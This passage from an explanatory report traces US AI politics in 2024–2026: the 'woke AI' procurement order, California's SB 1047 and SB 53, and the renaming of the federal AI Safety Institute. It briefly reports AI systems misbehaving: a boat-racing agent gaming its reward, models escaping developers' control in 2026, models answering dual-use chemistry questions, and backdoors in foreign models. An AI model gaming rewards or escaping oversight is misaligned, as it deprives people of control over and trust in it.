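None of these studies shows that developers intended the slant, which could also come from the training text or the raters. Researchers at MIT found in 2024 that reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, preferred left-leaning statements even when trained only on data meant to teach truthfulness. That data may itself have been slanted, but the result indicates that a company can produce a politically slanted model unintentionally. The company is still responsible for the slant if it knows about it and leaves it in place.

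### The order on "woke AI"

Trump acted on the complaint on July 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. At the signing, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). His main examples came from the Gemini episode, although he did not name Google. The White House text of the order describes a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and a model that said nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

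The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes these provisions at length.

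The word "intentionally" permits the accidental slant that researchers mostly find. Trump also told officials to allow for technical limits, and to let companies comply by disclosing a model's instructions and test results without handing over its weights.

The budget office turned the principles into rules on December 11, 2025, in a memo to the heads of departments and agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Companies that wanted contracts would have to measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and the rules exempted models that a contractor uses only for its own administration, as Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency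 Requirements* explains. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and paying too little attention to existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that would have let officials test a model and cancel the contract if the model failed. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called the draft unworkable. According to 商傳媒, the alliance argued that no supplier can guarantee perfect accuracy because language models produce probable answers rather than certain ones, and it asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts instead.

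The companies won much of this argument. The clause GSA issued in autumn 2026 requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and drops most references to the unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). The government may still ask for evidence about the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". On October 20 the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which Harper describes as mandatory in principle but adaptable to the risk of each purchase.

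### Is the order itself pressure on speech?

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" in letters to AI companies and urged them to fight it. His office argued that the government was using its buying power to make companies adopt political viewpoints, and that Republicans were mistaking factual answers for bias. As evidence of a conservative slant, Markey cited a statement generated by Grok that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, though a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence.

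Conservatives have a good answer to the constitutional charge. The government has to choose some chatbot for its employees, and may prefer one that doesn't lecture them. Trump published his demands, so companies and courts can examine them, whereas Biden's officials had pressed Facebook in private. Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

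The Supreme Court gives the government wide freedom to decide what to pay for, but ruled in 2013 that the government could not require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt an official view on prostitution as their own. By analogy, officials can probably ask for a neutral chatbot for the Army, but cannot demand that the same company make its public chatbot agree with them. This distinction is hard to apply because many companies sell the government a version of the model they sell everyone else. Trump seemed to welcome effects beyond government contracts, since Axios also quotes him encouraging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". Courts have not settled whether, or how far, the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

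A second objection concerns the wording. Trump named DEI as his example of ideological dogma and defined it to include unconscious bias and systemic racism, but he gave no conservative example. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she supported testing for bias but did not know what "ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the term to exclude companies whose answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for this, though an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

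Trump's order also resembles what the House subcommittee had condemned. Biden had asked for safeguards against "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs from software that the government bought, and his budget office made the relevant tests optional, whereas Trump's principles are mandatory. If a federal contract can make a company change its chatbot for everyone, as Biden's critics feared, it can do so under either president. The defence that procurement is harmless because companies can decline to sell also applies to both.

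Another Republican official provided a clearer example of government pressure than any the House committee published. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might have violated the state's consumer-protection law. The ranking was a lawful opinion, and Bailey had the power to sue. His office had spent three years arguing in court that federal officials could not pressure technology companies over lawful speech.

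Some Republicans want a general ban on federal agencies coercing AI providers to change content for partisan or ideological reasons. Trump asked Congress for one in his March 2026 policy framework for AI, and Rep. Hageman's office says her Preventing AI Censorship Act would impose one and give Americans a way to seek redress. If Congress passed such a law, a company that lost a contract over "unsolicited ideological content" might invoke it.

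## 2024: California's SB 1047 as an effective-altruist bill

While Jim Jordan's staff were investigating AI and speech, California nearly enacted a bill aimed only at preventing AI catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August by about three to one in each chamber, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. Many opponents said that effective altruists had written the bill, and they seldom mentioned censorship.

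### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The operations threshold matched the one in Biden's reporting rule. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, cheaper computing would not gradually bring small companies under the law. Someone who retrained a covered model became responsible for the new version if the retraining cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible.

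Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity

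Harm from information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere did not count.

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, prepare a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it for critical harms and take reasonable care to prevent them. The bill prohibited releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and from 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer every year.

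Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's place. A developer who took such care would not have broken the law even if a disaster followed. A developer who failed to take it could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also barred employers from punishing employees who warned state officials about a critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law.

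None of these duties concerned offensive speech, false information or bias. The word "equitable" appears only in the plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the bill with other states' efforts to deal with misinformation, abuse and discrimination.

### Who wrote it

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that promote it and often help to draft it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that Wiener had become interested in AI risk through conversations in San Francisco. Wiener published an outline in September 2023, then asked the three groups to help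 turn it into detailed legislation. Calvin said they put "additional technical meat on the bones", while Wiener stayed closely involved.

Other people then changed the draft. CalCompute came from Economic Security's wish list, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to effective altruism. The Assembly's privacy committee, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, secured wider whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Wiener added the $100 million threshold to reassure startups. In August, at Anthropic's request, he removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator.

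The most complete attack on the people who wrote the bill came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in Trump's White House. He wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name". Calvin's account supports this for much of the early technical drafting, but Ball's claim leaves out Wiener and the other two sponsors, and it fits the final text less well.

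### The attack on its authors

Ball published his essay in Pirate Wires, an outlet popular with the tech right. He reported that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it, and that it set up its lobbying arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for help. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services to companies covered by the bill. He said he would give up his stake after Pirate Wires reported on it. It is fair to question the funding and business interests of people who help write a law.

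Ball's other evidence was weaker. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills, which shows that the foundation and Wiener agreed about housing. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, offered no evidence. In reply to a list of effective-altruist groups that backed the bill, he wrote "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

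*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, paired SB 1047 with a federal proposal from the Center for AI Policy. The proposal would have required permits to develop many kinds of AI and created a registry of powerful chips. It would also have let officials shut down frontier development for six months or seize hardware in an emergency. The article called SB 1047 milder but attributed both to the same radical faction, and predicted that the faction's members would staff California's new regulator.

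The federal proposal, which had no sponsor in Congress, is not evidence of what was in Wiener's bill, which did not require a licence. The prediction about staffing is a better argument. Officials have to interpret words such as "unreasonable", so it matters who they are and what they believe. Reason was describing a version of the bill that still included the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener later removed. Under the final text, a nine-member board would have approved the thresholds and guidance, with one seat each for an expert in AI safety, the AI industry and the open-source community. Nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could have served.

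Some opponents concluded that the movement was changing. The newsletter From the New World argued that the campaign had merged effective altruists' fears with older arguments about terrorism, social media and party politics. It defined AI safety as "The fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI." Anyone who accepted that definition could reject a safety bill without reading it, because the label alone marked the bill's supporters as political adversaries.

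### Objections to the text

Many critics objected to the bill for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The best known was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In the Fortune article *‘The Godmother of AI’*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would make developers liable when others misused their models, although nobody can predict every use. She expected companies to respond by publishing fewer open models, which academic researchers and small firms depend on.

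If Meta published a model and a stranger stripped out its safeguards for far less than $10 million, the bill would still have held Meta responsible for having taken reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly criticizes the bill's opponents, notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a model capable of helping to make a weapon was careless, however well Meta had trained it to refuse. Li was right that the bill could discourage open release, but mainly of very large models with dangerous abilities, and existing negligence law might have had a similar effect.

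Supporters and opponents disagreed about how likely such models were. The Berkeley professor Ion Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese.

Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research team, was among the critics who wanted to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models. He gave Goldman the example of a ban on pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent. This approach works well when the user is a business that can be sued, such as an employer with biased hiring software, but it works badly for terrorism. Astral Codex Ten asked whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's regulations if it retrained a model to help with an attack. To prevent such an attack, a state has to regulate the developer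 or the companies that sell the computing power or the biological materials.

Critics also complained that the bill was vague. AEI, a conservative think tank, warned that reasonableness standards are "notoriously tricky to define". Courts have applied reasonable care to other products for centuries, but they had little experience applying it to AI, and developers had no agreed tests for many of the dangers.

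Critics of the bill also had financial interests. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most vocal opponents. Li's article did not mention this investment, which was at least as relevant as Hendrycks's startup, though neither helps readers judge whether Li's or Hendrycks's arguments were correct.

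### Jail and the "kill switch"

Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that under SB 1047 developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill would have required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires knowingly lying, and Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that honest mistakes and wrong predictions did not qualify. A founder whose model fell below the bill's cost threshold would not have had to certify anything.

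a16z, Andreessen's firm, came closer to the truth. It told listeners that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the regulator could mean jail for perjury, though it did not add that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. In August Wiener replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties, so the final bill threatened nobody with prison.

The "kill switch" claim is harder to judge. Li wrote on August 6 that every model above the threshold would need a way to shut it down at any time. Such a rule would have made open release impossible. Calvin called the claim false. A June amendment had limited the requirement for copies and modified versions to those the developer controlled, but another line still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore considered the wording ambiguous when Li wrote. Wiener fixed that line in August, and the final text required developers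 to be able to shut down only what they controlled.

The bill originally required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and stated that this did not mean certainty. Some critics still said developers would have to prove that a model never could. Wiener later changed the wording to "reasonable care".

Wiener himself made at least one misleading claim, writing in his July letter that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. According to Brookings, the bill still allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and Wiener removed that power in August at Anthropic's request. Brookings thought the change made the bill much less protective.

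### Democrats, voters and the veto

Democrats did more than Republicans to defeat the bill. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. On August 7, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Wiener to set it aside. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on federal guidance nobody had yet written. She cited a federal report that advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

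Lofgren also complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and other harms that AI was already causing. Li said much the same about bias and deepfakes. Conservatives had attacked Biden for the opposite, combining these subjects with catastrophic risk. Wiener told Goldman, "You can't do everything in one bill", and noted that the legislature was considering other bills on discrimination and deepfakes.

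Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li. Pelosi may have had another reason to oppose Wiener, who was interested in her House seat and might have to run against her daughter for it, according to Fortune (2024). That would not explain why the other eight opposed the bill. They all represented California, where many of the companies and investors fighting it were based, but Lofgren's objections were detailed enough to deserve an answer whatever her motives.

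Each side cited polls. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) cites 77% support among likely voters in a poll by a sponsor of the bill. That poll asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, which few people oppose in the abstract. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, warned respondents about heavy fines on small startups and orders from state bureaucrats before asking its question, and found more opposition than support. People from both sides then agreed on fairer wording. Astral Codex Ten reports that Californians backed the bill 62% to 25% in the resulting poll, with strong support from both Republicans and Democrats. Most respondents had probably not followed the debate, but the result does not suggest that Republican voters saw the bill as an attack on them.

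Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention effective altruism, prison or kill switches. He gave three main reasons:

1. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.
2. The bill ignored how people used a system. It applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model handled sensitive data or made important decisions.
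3. Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's first reason has some technical merit, because a small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Biden's reporting rule had set a lower threshold for models trained on that kind of data, and Newsom could have asked for the same. Astral Codex Ten objected that nobody in the debate wanted stricter rules for small models. Its anonymous sources blamed wealthy donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had lobbied against the bill, but they did not show that Conway changed Newsom's mind. Newsom had worried publicly about overregulation in May, and many prominent Democrats had asked for a veto.

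### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, some supporters considered a broader alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should back a single large bill that also dealt with disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had already supported SB 1047, and Ball wrote that some of them did not believe in catastrophic risk.

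Ball urged the safety movement not to ally with the left. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he warned that the movement, whose members he considered friends of technological progress, could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. This was generous, since he had recently called the same people a threat to technology. The danger he described was real, because an alliance would have vindicated conservatives who lumped AI safety together with the campaign against disinformation.

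Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Ball's approach. He based it on recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had appointed, which included Li. Wiener's office announced in September 2025 that the bill had passed with votes from both parties. Wiener kept SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He left out the general duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the yearly outside audit, so the new bill deals mainly with what companies must disclose. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

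The effective-altruist label seems to have played little part in the fight over SB 53. Opponents could have used it, because the sponsors Encode and Economic Security California Action were joined this time by the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. But the bill followed advice from a group that Li helped lead, which made it hard to portray as an effective-altruist scheme. Technology trade groups mostly argued that frontier AI was a matter for Congress. The charge of effective altruism returned that autumn in Washington, where Anthropic's support for state regulation had made the company a target.

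## 2025: the word "safety" leaves federal AI policy

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day. By the end of July his officials had removed the word "safety" from federal research agreements and from the name of the institute that tests AI models. They argued, often in the same document, that Biden's policies restricted speech and burdened companies, and that the United States had to stay ahead of its rivals, mainly China. The institute continued to test models, and in 2026 more companies agreed to the testing.

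### The official reasons

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later, he gave reasons in a second order. According to the text in the U.S. Code, he wanted to compete, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and he also objected to what AI might say, wanting it "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A White House fact sheet accused Biden of placing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, which exaggerated the reach of his reporting rule.

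In March NIST, the government's standards agency, sent new terms to researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a copy of a WIRED report, says that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. Concerns about speech and competition don't explain why NIST deleted "AI safety", since checking whether a model will help someone make nerve gas doesn't affect the model's politics.

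On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he said the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory.

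The charge of censorship fits the institute poorly. Companies chose whether to give it their models, its guidance was voluntary once the reporting rule was gone, and nobody has published an example of it asking a developer to suppress a lawful opinion. Its work on synthetic content came closest to dealing with speech. Its draft guidance also covered both biological weapons and child sexual abuse material, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, a copy of an article in The Verge. Few conservatives would call a safeguard against child sexual abuse material censorship.

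The fourth change came in the AI Action Plan, which Trump's advisers published on July 23, 2025, the day he signed the order on "woke AI". They told NIST to revise its risk framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". They justified this entirely on grounds of speech, saying the government had to ensure that "free speech flourishes in the era of AI". The framework did ask organisations to prioritise workforce diversity when managing AI risks, so the complaint about diversity had a basis in the text. Most of NIST's advice on false information was in its supplement on chatbots, and neither document specified which opinions a company should allow.

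The framework remained in place after the instruction. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a 2017 web page that the agency retitled in September 2026, still links to it and to a planned companion document on "Trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure.

### What the institute did under each name

The tasks Lutnick set were similar to the institute's existing work. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their ability to help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He added two tasks that reflected the administration's interests: assessing Chinese and other foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

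| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 to early 2025 | The renamed center, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tests for dangerous abilities; voluntary guidance, including on synthetic content | Tests focused on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry; assessment of foreign models; opposition to foreign rules |
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two on new terms, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
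| Budget | $10 million for 2024 | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | One director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025 | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Test results | Published for some American models | Reports on models stopped in 2026 |

The company agreements show most clearly how the government's language differed from the institute's work. The institute signed its first two in August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said they would advance "safe and trustworthy AI innovation". In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test models before and after release. It had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described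 a sharp change in an administration that had put speed first. Officials avoided the word "safety" and spoke of "AI security".

One project on catastrophic risk continued through both renamings of the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds tools for evaluating models. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. In October 2026, after the second renaming, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about procedures that a legitimate chemist or a poisoner could use. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 leading models got roughly half the questions right, and the best about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could do harm.

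The center still examined political content. The Action Plan directed it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of how often DeepSeek's models repeated the party's narratives. A libertarian might accept this as information for buyers, but the AI Safety Institute's advice had also been voluntary.

### Staff, money and secrecy

In February 2025 NIST's employees expected hundreds of dismissals, and the institute's supporters feared it would lose much of its staff. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios (2025) that Trump would do better to keep the technical staff even if he wanted a different policy. The institute survived but had trouble keeping leaders. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after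 three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), and the head of NIST became acting director.

The center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Congress had given the institute no more money under Biden, so the new name did not cause the shortage. Some Republicans wanted to make the center permanent, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte of California that would write it into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

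The loss of public information was more serious. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. That month the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A nonprofit sued for records about the framework and reached an agreement with the government, which then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

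A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help hackers, which is a reason for some secrecy but does not explain why the government should hide the rules for testing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the center more money.

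The center still publishes some material. On November 24, 2026, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Guidance on method helps other testers, but it does not give the public test results for any particular model.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

The "SI" in that title comes from an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Laws kept the old term. Trump said the new term better reflected the technology's "transformative capabilities", so his reason was promotional and unrelated to speech or burdens on industry. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Action Plan's website, *President Trump's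 SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence".

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law calls artificial intelligence, which includes software as simple as a spam filter. Nick Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for a machine far cleverer than people, and made it the title of his 2014 book on why such a machine might destroy them. The administration had removed "safety", a word associated with catastrophic-risk research, and adopted another word from the same field. Compliance was uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on government web pages, and reported that Newsom had told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump called people who used the old term "the enemy". In early December, however, he said the technology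 might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### How others changed their words

On February 14, 2025, before Lutnick acted, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In December 2025, the international network of such institutes also removed "safety" from its name.

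American advocates adjusted their arguments to the new government. When NIST faced staff cuts, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, and that the harm to national security would be "immense". He still spoke of "critical AI safety concerns" in the same statement. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that losing the staff would hurt American leadership in AI. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They treated advanced AI as a matter of national security and proposed deterrence, keeping the technology from terrorists, and competition with China. Hendrycks had long worried about weapons and hostile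 states, so his emphasis had changed more than his beliefs.

In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers. It told The National (2026) and other outlets that the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out Trump's plan.

The companies' motives are harder to establish. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a reference to Biden's voluntary commitments from its website. After watchdogs noticed, it said it still stood by them and would add a section showing how it met them. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 without giving a reason in the filing, but it was reorganising its business at the time. Elon Musk's promise to rename his AI unit after Trump's order is the only clear case of a company changing its wording to match the government's. TechRadar's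 *'Yes, we will make that change'* judged that the new term overstated what the technology could do.

Many people kept using the word "safety." In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wrote about "AI assurance" in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Eleven days later it returned to "safety" in the title of *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

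### Clarification or damage?

People who welcomed the change could say that it ended the confusion Christiano had warned about in 2022. A center that tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons is easier to defend to a conservative than one that might also address fairness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for Carson's group, said that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name and credited bipartisan support. The 2026 agreements and the progress of Obernolte's bill support this account. xAI, which had never signed Biden's commitments, now let the government test its models.

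Critics answered that the names described real priorities. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. A researcher who worked with the institute told WIRED anonymously that ignoring fairness could let discriminatory algorithms go unchecked. Losing the work on synthetic content was bad for conservatives too, since that work could help victims of fake sexual images, whom Trump had promised to protect when he signed a law against such images in May 2025.

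The critics' best argument is that "security" leaves out dangers that involve no attacker. Engineers generally use "security" for protection against an attacker and "safety" for protection against accidents. A terrorist who misuses a chatbot is an attacker, but a model could escape its developer's control without one. When Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to promote AI "innovation and security", he treated AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's list of tasks had mentioned malicious behaviour in foreign systems but not the loss of control over American ones.

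The Action Plan still called for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. But when American models escaped their developers' control in 2026, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November his administration had not said how it would check compliance.

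## 2025–2026: David Sacks and the argument from funding

David Sacks, Trump's AI czar in 2025, thought Americans distrusted AI because rich donors had paid to frighten them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would benefit it. A few weeks later he extended the accusation to the foundations and nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk.

### Jack Clark's essay

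Sacks was answering Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who hopes the shapes in a dark bedroom are clothes on a chair, then turns on the light and finds real creatures. He called himself an optimist about what AI could do, but also "deeply afraid".

Clark gave two main reasons. The first drew on a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, which he and Dario Amodei described in 2016. The program scored more by driving in circles, hitting the same target and catching fire, than it would have by finishing the race. Clark thought that training a chatbot to score well on helpfulness had the same flaw. Second, he saw AI starting to write parts of the software that would produce its successors. He proposed a mild remedy, which was for the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, children's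 safety and misbehaving models. But he also said that a crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and a suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit a crisis.

Sacks replied on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that this frustration had been building for months.

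Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, so Sacks was right that it supported state regulation. The rest of the charge is weak. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, hiring or the government's own use of AI, and SB 53 exempted startups from its heaviest requirements. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei answered that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also claimed common ground with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, backed Anthropic, but his support probably did the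 company little good with Republicans.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

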